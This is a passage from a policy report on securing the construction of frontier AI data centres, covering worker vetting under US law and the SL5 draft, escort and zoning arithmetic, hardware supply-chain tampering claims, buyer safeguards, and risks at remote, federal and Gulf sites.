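| Employment history | False claims about jobs or qualifications; unexplained gaps | Anything former employers did not notice or will not discuss |
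| Government clearance | Foreign ties, money problems and other weaknesses, through records and interviews | What the person will do later |

Construction firms discuss the right-to-work check more than any other, but it is the least informative about security. Many US employers use E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new employee's details with government records. Andress, who handles compliance for the builder Caddell, told a House committee that the company runs it on every US hire, which is more than the law requires. Other firms may be less thorough. In November 2026 the government gave more than 1,500 federal contractors 30 days to prove that they were complying with E-Verify rules, according to *Trump administration puts more than 1.5K contractors on notice over E-Verify compliance* (Christ, 2026). Even with perfect compliance, an owner would know only that its workers could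 legally hold their jobs, which may also be true of a spy.

A government clearance involves deeper vetting, but a private company cannot simply order one for its electricians. The US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* ties this kind of vetting to positions that could materially affect national security. Canada screens workers for organisations that need access to sensitive government information or secure sites, or that have government contracts with security requirements (Government of Canada's *Personnel security screening overview*). A commercial data centre with no such contract has no obvious way to get its workers screened like this.

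US law also limits what private employers can ask and how they can use the answers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from an outside firm needs the applicant's written permission, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, religion and national origin.

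The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew some of its guidance in 2026, but the law has not changed. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026) makes this point about the guidance withdrawn in June. The law firm Littler expects the commission to look harder at employers who appear to treat people differently by national origin. In November, AGC reported that the commission had also withdrawn its guidance on criminal records. That guidance had discouraged blanket bans on applicants with convictions, partly because these can exclude some racial groups more than others. Employers can still face claims under Title VII, and some states have their own rules.

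Vetting is also difficult for the site's owner because it does not employ most of these workers. It can require checks in its contracts, but a small subcontractor may carry them out and keep the results.

### The SL5 Task Force's sensitivity levels

The most detailed public proposal for vetting people around frontier AI comes from the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for Security Level 5. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in an organisation to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The draft describes the main features of these levels, and a separate framework document defines them in full.

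| Level | Who it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with ordinary corporate access | Baseline checks, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks; rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Positions with more sensitive access | The same type of agreement and monitoring as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive again | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
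| SenL-4 | The level below weight custodians | Interviews with the person and their referees, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving; rescreening every 13 months |

At every level, people fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The employer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Higher levels require more frequent rescreening, and some events, such as a move to a more sensitive role, trigger it early.

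Only people at SenL-5 may enter a "Red Zone" without an escort. A Red Zone is an area where equipment may store or process protected information, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 holder to stay with them the whole time, and somebody must log what they do.

The levels are mainly for people who work with the finished system. The draft extends them to outside developers, and its escort rule covers vendors, but the rules on personnel and escorts do not mention building trades. Rescreening would also do little on a construction site. Crews finished a data hall at Abilene in about ten months, so most builders would leave before their first rescreening, even at SenL-5. An unfinished hall holds no protected information, so it is unclear when the Red Zone rule would begin to apply. An owner could still apply the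 levels to builders, but would have to decide which level each trade belongs at.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough even for operating staff. They call it "inherently limited" and list it first among their open questions. SL5 is meant to withstand an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion, and company background checks were not designed to detect that kind of preparation. Their draft suggests that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. It also relies on other protections in case vetting fails, such as requiring two people to approve any critical operation on a model.

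### How many escorts would a site need?

An owner that cannot vet everybody well could instead have trusted people watch the others work. Builders of classified facilities use specialists called construction surveillance technicians for this. Providing enough of them would be difficult on a site the size of Abilene.

Suppose 4,000 people work on one shift. With one cleared observer for every ten workers, the site needs 400 observers on that shift. With one for every fifty, it needs 80. Both ratios are assumptions. If the site runs two such shifts a day, seven days a week, and each observer works five shifts a week, it has to employ 1,120 observers at the first ratio or 224 at the second.

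Escorting workers, the cheaper option, may not achieve much. One American supervisor for every 20 to 40 workers did not stop the KGB from bugging the new US embassy in Moscow. At the ratio the Soviets used when building their embassy in Washington, a shift of 4,000 would need about 1,200 observers. The SL5 draft would make escorts even harder to find, because it requires them to be at SenL-5, the level for the few people trusted with model weights.

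Zoning reduces the number of observers needed by limiting close observation to sensitive areas, such as network rooms and the space around the racks. If only one worker in ten needs to enter these areas, the site needs 40 observers per shift, at one observer for every ten workers. If the areas also need close watching for only two of the ten months that a hall takes to build, the owner pays for 80 observer-months per shift instead of 4,000, a reduction of 98 percent. The owner can then afford to choose and vet those 40 observers properly. Thorough checks on the workers inside the zone also become much more realistic, because there are 400 of them to check instead of 4,000.

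The choice of zones and months matters a lot, though. Moscow shows that an owner cannot ignore the structure until the computers arrive, so the months that need watching include the time just before crews close up a wall or floor around a sensitive room. A sensible zone is one where a single change could do serious harm and would be hard to find afterwards. Distance from the servers is not enough to define these zones, because someone who wants to shut a campus down might be more interested in the power or cooling plant, which can stand well outside the data halls. An electrician in the network room would have much more opportunity to do damage than a worker who paves the car park, even if both had the same criminal record.

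Zoning also slows the work. Crews at Abilene moved from hall to hall, but strict zones would stop some crews from doing so and make others wait for an escort. Contractors therefore need to know about the zones before they agree the schedule and the price.

### Should nationality count?

Some people would go further and treat workers from rival countries as suspects. The counterintelligence argument is that a foreign government has more power over some workers than others, because it can threaten their relatives at home, use its own laws to demand their help, or appeal to their loyalty. Governments take this seriously. For example, the US standards text that the SL5 draft builds on lists citizenship and nationality among the possible criteria for screening outside developers.

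The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on how easily workers can be pressured, and nationality is a poor measure of that. An immigrant may have no family left in their country of birth, or may have fled its government. A US-born worker may have close relatives in the same country, or large debts that make a bribe attractive. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine at the Moscow embassy, helped the KGB.

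A rule based on origin would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. About 35 percent of US construction craft workers are foreign-born, almost double the share across all industries, according to Glass Magazine. At that share, a site of 4,000 people would have 1,400 foreign-born workers, many of whom may be US citizens. Even in the best case for the rule, where exactly one person on the site works for a foreign state and that person is certain to be foreign-born, it would shorten the list of suspects by about two thirds and leave 1,399 innocent people on it. Asking who enters the sensitive zones would shorten the list further, and would work wherever the insider was born.

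Singling out workers by national origin could break Title VII, and it would be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong. The industry would also struggle to replace them. A trade group estimates that construction needs 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Fear can also keep workers away from a site where nobody is under investigation. A superintendent in Mobile, Alabama, said that half his crew stopped coming after an immigration raid on a different site nearly 230 miles away (Rogelberg, 2026). That case was extreme, and a company's own vetting rule would probably frighten fewer people than a raid. In AGC's survey, 71 percent of firms reported no effect from immigration enforcement in the previous six months, but 12 percent said that workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumoured enforcement.

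The SL5 draft suggests a fairer approach. Whatever passport people hold, it requires them to report foreign contacts from SenL-3 upwards, and SenL-4 adds a requirement to give notice of travel. An owner could ask everyone who enters a sensitive zone the same questions and take legal advice on how to use the answers. Right-to-work checks are also useful, because someone who fears deportation is easier to blackmail.

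A site also depends on its workers to report a stranger in a locked room or a panel that somebody has opened. The electrician who spoke to Chow said undocumented workers at Abilene were too scared to "speak out about anything". Workers who think their employer suspects them because of where they were born might keep quiet too.

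## Can equipment arrive already compromised?

Supervising a building site does not prevent tampering that happens before equipment arrives. The precast concrete for the US embassy in Moscow, for example, was already compromised when it reached the site. An AI campus receives far more complicated equipment, from factories in many countries. Public evidence that any of this equipment has arrived compromised is weaker than some accounts suggest. But buyers have limited ways to check, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

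### Two supply chains

Equipment reaches a campus through two largely separate supply chains. One brings computing equipment, including servers, the accelerators (specialised AI chips) inside them, network gear, and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). The other brings building equipment, such as transformers, generators, cooling machines, switchgear (which directs and cuts off electric power), and the industrial controllers that run all of these.

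| | Computing equipment | Building equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual buyer | Cloud provider or AI company | Developer or contractor |
| Makers | A few chip designers, with much of the manufacturing in Taiwan | Many firms worldwide, with Chinese makers strong in some grid components |
| Why buyers trust it | Familiar brands, signed firmware, monitoring once it is running | Long service records, engineering standards, factory tests |
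| What tampering could threaten | Model weights, training results, availability | Mainly power and cooling, and so availability |
| Who usually checks it | Security and IT staff | Engineers looking for faults |

Buyers have some reason to trust a transformer because it is mostly steel, copper and oil, with little computer code to attack. However, *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) reports that experts regard the monitors and digital controls that come with transformers as possible targets. Duane Highley, the head of a US electricity supplier, told Behr and Vasquez that the danger depends on how well the owner protects the communication circuits.

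Some of the code in a server runs where ordinary security software cannot inspect it. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that manages the server, even when the server is switched off. It can install firmware updates and control how the server starts. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, counts attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware can remain after staff reinstall the operating system, and sometimes after they replace the disks.

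Guo and Tomlinson also describe the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", which they blame on intense demand. Their draft covers only the computing environment, not the building systems. They cite real supply-chain attacks on software, including one in December 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, but name no equivalent case for hardware.

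Shortages make buyers less choosy. According to *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* (Adra, Geyer and Dahl, 2026), transformers, switchgear, generators and specialised cooling equipment can each take more than 24 months to arrive. Some owners are trying to fit lead times of 24 to 30 months into an 18-month construction schedule. A developer in that position may take whatever a factory can deliver, or accept a substitute that nobody has assessed.

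US buyers often cannot buy equipment made at home. In *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross*, E&E News reported that about 85 percent of new orders for US utility transformers had gone abroad over the previous decade. It also cited a 2017 finding that only one US manufacturer made the special steel needed for transformer cores. These figures are old, but they show how much the country depended on foreign suppliers before the AI building boom.

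At least one frontier AI developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, has sourced electrical transformers from China. Customs records show that an xAI affiliate imported 2,218 metric tons of them for its data centre in Tennessee, in at least eight shipments starting in October 2024, according to Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. Musk had named transformers as one of the main bottlenecks for AI companies, and xAI also bought some from a South Korean manufacturer. The records don't show whether anyone had altered the Chinese transformers.

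### What did the Gladstone study claim?

Much of the public concern about Chinese parts in AI data centres comes from Gladstone AI, the firm whose researchers heard about two unnamed attacks on such sites. In April 2025 it published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The researchers had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, staff at leading AI companies, and executives of firms that design and build data centres. In November 2024 they also went with former special forces and intelligence personnel to visit a data centre that housed AI clusters.

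Some of the study's claims about hardware are much easier to check than others. Harris and Harris removed many details before publication, so the public version often gives conclusions without the reasons for them.

| Claim | Basis given in the public version |
|---|---|
| Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors, and some Chinese transformers are known to have had back-door electronics | A link to a story by the broadcaster CBN, with no test results |
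| ASPEED, a company based in Taiwan, makes 70 percent of the world's BMC chips | A named company and a market share that others can check |
| An attacker who controlled a BMC could do serious harm | Details redacted, with a footnote to a private communication from one named person |
| Screening hardware on arrival is not enough against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain | Unnamed sources, with the methods redacted |
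| Only full control of the supply chain, from mining to installation, guarantees safety | One unnamed former intelligence official |

There are good reasons to redact a document like this, and intelligence officials rarely agree to be named, but readers have to take the most alarming claims on trust. Gladstone advises on AI security, so it also has a commercial interest in how seriously people take those claims.

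ASPEED's market share matters because a single flaw or successful infiltration could affect a large part of the world's servers. It is not evidence that anyone has compromised the company's chips. Harris and Harris expect that China already targets ASPEED, but they do not show that it has succeeded. They recommend a simpler replacement chip that outsiders could audit, and suggest that the government guarantee to buy it. They also note that the BMC is modular in Nvidia's more recent Blackwell systems, which include the GB200 chips at Abilene. That may make it easier for an owner to inspect or replace the BMC without discarding the rest of the server.

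### The transformer that went to Sandia

The claim about back doors in transformers comes mostly from the case of one transformer. In September 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a US federal agency that sells electricity, ordered it from the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Huapeng for a substation in Colorado. It weighed about 250 tons, cost nearly $3 million and arrived in Houston in the summer of 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told the manufacturer to cancel delivery and installation. WAPA then sent the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*.

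WAPA had paid for the transformer and belongs to the Energy Department, which wanted it tested, although newspapers called the episode a seizure. People familiar with the case told Behr and Vasquez that the tests took place. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were suspicious of a monitor that checks the transformer's insulating oil. Jim Cai, who represents Jiangsu Huapeng in North America, denied that the company's equipment had a back door. He said the electronic accessories came from US and British manufacturers, as WAPA had requested.

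If Cai is right, the transformer's country of origin was a poor guide to who had made its electronics. A Chinese transformer might have an American controller, and a buyer who avoided Chinese transformers might still get an American one with a Chinese controller.

On 1 May 2020 President Trump issued an order restricting grid equipment from foreign adversaries. A specialist in industrial control systems then claimed that a back door found in a Chinese transformer had prompted the order. Experts at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gave this claim a credibility score of zero because the specialist had offered no evidence and was in no position to know. WAPA's chief executive would not discuss what had happened to the transformer, saying that this was protected information about critical infrastructure.

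The strongest support for the claim came in July 2021, when Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, said in an interview that the laboratory had found hardware that somebody had put into the transformer. Mabee (2021), a private citizen, quoted the interview in a complaint to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US power grid. According to Secure the Grid, a campaign group that supports Mabee, Saddler said the hardware could allow "somebody in China to switch it off". The commission rejected the complaint about three years later.

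Saddler's statement deserves more weight than the 2020 rumours because his old job could have given him access to the results. But he had left the government by the time he made it, and Secure the Grid concedes that many details of the findings remain undisclosed. Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* quotes a 2021 US intelligence estimate, which says that China's position as the leading supplier of advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks". The quoted passage describes what could happen and doesn't report anything that officials had found.

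So the public record confirms that officials were worried enough to divert a transformer and test it, but not that they found a back door. Harris and Harris are wrong to treat the back door as an established fact. They may have seen better evidence that they could not publish, but readers cannot assume so.

Acting on the suspicion meant that WAPA had to replace a transformer it had waited nearly two years for. About a month after sending the transformer to Sandia, WAPA signed a $6.1 million contract for a replacement and for two pieces of equipment for other sites. An AI developer with investors waiting and no spare might find it much harder to reject a delivery over a suspicion it could not prove.

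### Inverters and server boards

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. AI campuses with their own solar farms or battery storage need inverters. In May 2025, according to Utility Dive, Reuters reported that US officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The report relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said that officials had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The Chinese government objected to what it called the "smearing" of its infrastructure achievements.

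Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the officials had examined, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the undocumented radios were common. An undocumented radio is a security problem because the owner cannot protect a connection it does not know about. But it was not necessarily installed to enable an attack. For example, a manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products and document it badly.

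The Energy Department later looked into this and found no definitive evidence of hidden devices, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The department thought hidden communications in a single inverter would be unlikely to affect the whole grid. Coordinated interference at many sites could do more damage but would be harder to carry out. The finding does not rule out suspicious results that officials could not explain, but it comes from a named department and counts against the anonymous account.

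In July 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), nevertheless put foreign-produced inverters on its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It reasoned that foreign companies could use remote connections to switch inverters off or collect data, and that the United States lacked a secure supply of its own. The restriction covered inverters from every foreign country, so it should not be read as a finding that Chinese manufacturers had tampered with theirs. It applies only to new models. Touriño Jacobo (2026) points out in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* that owners can keep their existing inverters and retailers can continue to sell models that are already approved.

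In August 2026 the FCC (2026) narrowed the restriction to inverters that connect to the public grid and can communicate remotely, by radio or cable. The Department of War had advised that other inverters could cause only local problems, which their owners could generally manage. This makes sense for a regulator concerned with the grid, but for a data centre, a local problem could be the loss of its own power supply.

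In the best-known allegation about computing equipment, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards during their manufacture for Supermicro, a US server company. The magazine relied on unnamed officials and company insiders. Supermicro denied the story, as did Apple and Amazon, which the magazine had named as affected customers. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

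Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards described in the Supermicro story. This seriously weakens the story, because the alleged chips were physical objects and many security teams had a strong reason to look for them. The story therefore adds very little to the case that AI servers arrive compromised. The lack of a board does not show that such an attack is impossible, and a buyer still needs some way to check what it has bought.

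### What can a buyer do, and in what order?

NIST's Special Publication 800-161 is the main US guidance on security risks from suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt it for hardware in their draft SL5 standard. Most of its measures have to start long before equipment reaches the site.

The first step is to assess suppliers. SP 800-161 recommends that an organisation list the direct suppliers that could pose a cybersecurity risk, what each one provides, which project uses it and how critical that project is. The buyer can then concentrate on the suppliers that matter most, such as those that provide BMCs or power system controllers. The assessment covers who owns a supplier, whether a foreign government could influence it, how it manages security, and whether it checks its own suppliers. The Energy Department's advice on inverters similarly recommends a tiered approach to components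 from countries that the US government considers a concern.

A private buyer may know too little to do this well. Highley told Behr and Vasquez that when electricity companies asked the government what it could tell them about threats, "They said, 'Google it,' literally." Some industry officials said the government had also tested WAPA's transformer without warning the major power companies. AI developers could have the same problem, because a supplier's public documents won't include what an intelligence agency knows about it.

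The next step is to put the requirements into contracts, including those that subcontractors sign. NIST calls this "flow-down". On a campus with about 90 subcontractors, an owner that sets rules only for its main contractors could easily miss the firm that chooses a controller. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to look at their suppliers' suppliers and beyond. Harris and Harris recommend that server makers disclose where they get their BMC chips.

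Adra and colleagues advise parties to agree in the contract on rules for substituting equipment, mainly because a different machine can force an expensive redesign. Those rules could also protect security if they required the owner's approval before anyone swapped a sensitive component. However, Adra and colleagues also advise suppliers to cap their liability and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue. If a compromised part shut down a campus, the supplier might owe only a small share of what the shutdown cost.

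A buyer also needs a chain of custody, a record of who held an item at each step from manufacture to installation. NIST's control text, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, calls for strong identification of components and ways to resist or detect tampering in transit. In practice this can mean serial numbers, seals, and a signature whenever an item changes hands. A gap in the record shows the buyer which items to inspect first, though it does not prove tampering, and it gives investigators a starting point if a problem appears years later. Such records would have helped the investigators of the Brussels bugging.

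The record needs to continue on site, where equipment may wait for months. Long lead times encourage developers to order early, sometimes before finishing the design. If the hall is late, the equipment sits in a yard or warehouse. Adra and colleagues suggest that contracts specify who stores it, who insures it and who bears any loss. These are commercial protections against theft and damage. If someone opens an item and closes it again, nothing is missing or visibly damaged, so the tampering may not prompt a claim or questions.

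Guarded storage needs a locked area, a short list of people who may enter, a log of who enters, and one company clearly in charge. NIST recommends checking equipment for tampering when it has left areas the organisation controls. On a construction site, the company that will use the equipment may not control any of the storage areas. At Abilene, Oracle owned the chips, while the contractor DPR ran logistics for everyone.

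A 250-ton transformer is too big to store in a locked cage, but its owner could protect the parts most worth attacking by sealing the control cabinet or storing the electronics separately until engineers are ready to fit them. Servers are easier to lock away, and a buyer can shorten their time in storage by having the racks delivered only when their hall is ready. This depends on the builder keeping to the schedule, and Adra and colleagues suggest it is optimistic to expect that.

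Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods that include X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST adds that changes such as new packaging or a move to a different factory should prompt a closer look. Buyers should also check for counterfeits, which are a more ordinary problem than sabotage. A counterfeit part may only be unreliable, but its presence shows that something from outside the official supply chain got in.

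For devices that contain code, the buyer can verify the firmware. The manufacturer signs each version cryptographically, and the device or its owner checks the signature before the code runs. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that checks software before it runs. Some devices can also use attestation to report what code they are running. A valid signature shows that the code is what the manufacturer released, but that code may still be harmful, and an attacker may have compromised the manufacturer itself. Every component with its own firmware needs this check, including the accelerators, network cards, storage controllers and baseboard management controller (BMC). Industrial controllers, particularly older designs, often lack these features, so the building equipment may get much less scrutiny than the servers.

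Acceptance testing is the buyer's last chance to refuse the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. For example, an accelerator should reject unsigned code and stop the rest of the server from reading its protected memory. Acceptance tests on building equipment usually check things like whether a transformer can carry its load, and a transformer with an undocumented radio inside could pass. A buyer who wants the test to cover security has to write this into the contract, since a supplier can fairly object to criteria it first hears about on delivery.

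### Why inspection and testing give limited assurance

Finding nothing wrong in a sample of units is good evidence about how a manufacturer usually makes a product, but the units that nobody examined could still be compromised. Few buyers have the time and specialist staff to check every unit thoroughly, and some kinds of examination damage the item. Modern chips are also far too complex for a buyer to account for every part. Testers find only the kinds of problems they think to test for, so confirming that a security feature works does not rule out some other, unwanted function.

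According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests and later produce wrong results without warning. Chip makers miss these accidental faults even though they know their own designs and have strong commercial reasons to catch them. A buyer who knows less about the chip should not expect to find every deliberate change.

The unnamed former official in the Gladstone study concluded from this kind of problem that only full control of the supply chain would be enough. No AI company has such control, and Harris and Harris themselves say that moving the critical supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years. Taken literally, the official's standard would rule out every AI data centre now in use. It is more useful as a reminder not to rely on inspection alone, as the Americans did in Moscow.

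An owner can also limit how much depends on any one component. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They ask for other precautions if a buyer can find only one supplier. Building equipment needs few outside connections, and removing the unnecessary ones reduces the harm a compromised controller can do. Spare transformers also help, because the owner can do without a suspicious unit while it is away for testing.

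All of these checks need to continue after the campus opens. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so replacement parts keep arriving for as long as the site runs. An operator in a hurry to restart a training job may be even less willing than the builder was to wait for an inspection.

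## What does a remote or foreign site change?

Workers and equipment increasingly have to travel a long way to reach the largest AI campuses. Developers plan to put 67 percent of new US data centres in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Other campuses are going up on federal land or in the Gulf. A site's location affects how quickly help can reach it and which country's law applies to its workers. In 2026, location also determined which sites were within range of hostile drones.

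### Why build somewhere remote?

Developers choose remote or foreign sites mainly to get power. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) predicted that one training run would use a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Connecting a new power plant to the US grid typically takes four to six years, and state and local zoning can add more years. Data centres that answer users' requests work best near those users, but a training campus can go wherever its owner finds electricity, land and permits. Anthropic needs such campuses and was arguing for faster permits, so it had a reason to stress the obstacles.

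Some developers build a power station alongside the data centre. The original plan for Stratos, a campus in rural Utah, covered 40,000 acres and included a 9-gigawatt power station with its own gas pipeline. A plant like that is a second large construction project with its own contractors, and everything on the campus depends on it. It also replaces the owner's reliance on a long power line with reliance on a long gas pipeline.

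### What gets harder, and what gets easier?

Rural towns rarely have enough housing for construction workers. Oracle (2026) expects its Shackelford County site in Texas to need 5,000 of them. In nearby Abilene, data centre workers and the expansion of an air base have already made housing scarce, according to The Texas Tribune. Developers therefore put up temporary camps and offer game rooms, shuttle rides and steak dinners to compete for electricians and welders, as described in The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026).

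A workers' camp can help security, because if most workers sleep in one place and arrive by shuttle, the owner has a second list of workers to compare with the badge records. But the camp also brings in cooks, cleaners and drivers, who may learn a lot about the project, and crews from different firms eat together and talk about their work. The owner has much less right to watch people there than on the site, because the camp is their home.

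A remote site's perimeter can be very long. If the original Stratos site were a square, its boundary would run for about 32 miles. The project's backer, Kevin O'Leary, has since agreed to shrink the site to a quarter of that area, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, but that would only halve the boundary, to 16 miles. An owner does not have to guard all of it equally. One square mile of buildings needs a 4-mile fence, and if it stood in the middle of the original site, it would have more than three miles of open land on every side. An intruder on foot would need about an hour to cross that land, while a data centre in a city may have a public pavement outside its wall.

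A buffer zone is useful only if somebody is watching it and somebody can respond. If the nearest police are 40 minutes away, the site's own guards, fences and locks have to hold off an intruder for that long, and a half-built hall may not have locks yet. A remote site therefore needs more of its own guards than one near a police station, and needs them earlier.

Having few roads makes it easier to check who is coming in. Sheriff's deputies found 13 people without legal status on their way to Meta's Hyperion site just by stopping trucks. But if there is only one road, an accident or a blockade can stop every delivery. If there is only one fibre route, a single cut can disconnect the site, including any cameras and alarms that a security company monitors from elsewhere.

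Strangers also have fewer reasons to be near an isolated site, so they are easier to notice. Most of this benefit comes after construction ends, because a stranger does not stand out among 5,000 workers from dozens of firms.

### Private land, federal land and the Gulf

The table compares the three main kinds of site. Much of it is uncertain because companies and governments publish far more about power and jobs than about guards.

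| | Private rural land in the US | US federal land | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Abilene, Hyperion | Paducah, Savannah River | Stargate UAE |
| Who guards the build | Guards hired by the developer or contractors, with local police on call | Depends on the lease | Unclear at ground level; the state is planning air defences |
| Law on vetting workers | Federal and state | Federal, with state law possibly playing a smaller role | The host country's |
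| Public security terms | General rules on foreign investors and suppliers | Planned standards, for government projects only | The UAE must cut AI ties with China |

On private land, the owner decides how to protect the site, mostly through its contracts. The US government can review foreign investment in data centres, and the Commerce Department can restrict technology suppliers from certain countries. However, the department had not finalised any supply-chain rules specifically for data centres by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. These powers concern owners, suppliers and customers, so the developer still decides who can enter the site.

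The US government began opening federal land to AI data centres in July 2025. The Energy Department chose four sites, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *America's AI Action Plan*. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had invited for Oak Ridge and had turned to Kentucky and Ohio.

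The Kentucky project is a $100 billion campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or about 13 to 1, the same ratio as at Meta's private site in El Paso. At Savannah River, which belongs to the US nuclear weapons complex, the government picked the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease in phases. The plan includes 2 gigawatts of on-site power generation (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*).

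Military bases are another option. Anthropic recommended leasing Defense Department land and pointed to a data centre project at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California, which had been through environmental review in 2024. Its main argument was that federal land avoids state and local zoning, not that it is more secure.

A company that leases federal land does not automatically get the agency's guards or workers with security clearances, even though the government has long experience of guarding nuclear sites and bases. The lease has to specify who controls the construction entrance, who checks the crews and whether government inspectors can enter the halls. The Savannah River negotiations are a chance to agree these terms before construction starts. The agency also has to consider its own security, because thousands of private builders would be working next to a sensitive site.

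The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for technical standards for "high-security AI data centers". Hanson Bridgett says these would apply only to government projects, so a commercial campus might not have to meet them, even on federal land.

The best-known overseas campus is in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the plan for the 5-gigawatt project originally covered 10 square miles. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster under construction since 2025. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for advanced US chips and other technology.

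That agreement deals with one rival's influence on the project, but there is no public reporting on who guards the entrances or vets the builders. A US tenant would have to rely on local law and its partner's checks, and US records contain little about workers who have never lived in the United States. The US government has rules for secure rooms that it builds abroad, but they don't cover a commercial campus.

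The host country has a lot of control over the construction, as it did with the US embassy in Moscow, so a tenant that wants its own inspectors on site needs that right in the agreement. But the UAE is a US partner with a large financial stake in the project's success, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with the site.

The war with Iran has made the Gulf's disadvantages more obvious. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been a target in the war. Officials are now considering spreading the later phases across the country, putting some facilities underground or inside mountains, and adding missile and drone interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

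Spreading a campus out protects it from missiles but makes it harder to guard on the ground. A square site of 10 square miles has a boundary of about 13 miles. Five square sites with the same total area would have about 28 miles of boundary and need five sets of gates, guards and storage yards. The UAE might reasonably accept this, since a missile could do more damage in a minute than most intruders could, but it would still need to budget for the extra supervision.

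### Which sites were attacked in 2026?

Attacks on data centres became a regular part of war in 2026. CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of conflict, reports a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). At least one hit a building site.

On 14 October, Ukrainian drones struck an unfinished data centre in Balakovo, Russia. It belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its leading AI developers. The building was due to be finished in early 2027 and to hold about 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Russian state media had reported that it would also house the country's biggest supercomputer.

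Sberbank confirmed the attack and said that all its services were working normally, but an unfinished data centre probably has few services to interrupt. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that some commentators took the lack of disruption as a sign that Sberbank protected its data centres better than the technology company Yandex, whose taxi and food delivery services had suffered after similar strikes. The more serious harm may be a delay to the supercomputer, and Sberbank has not said whether any computing equipment was damaged.

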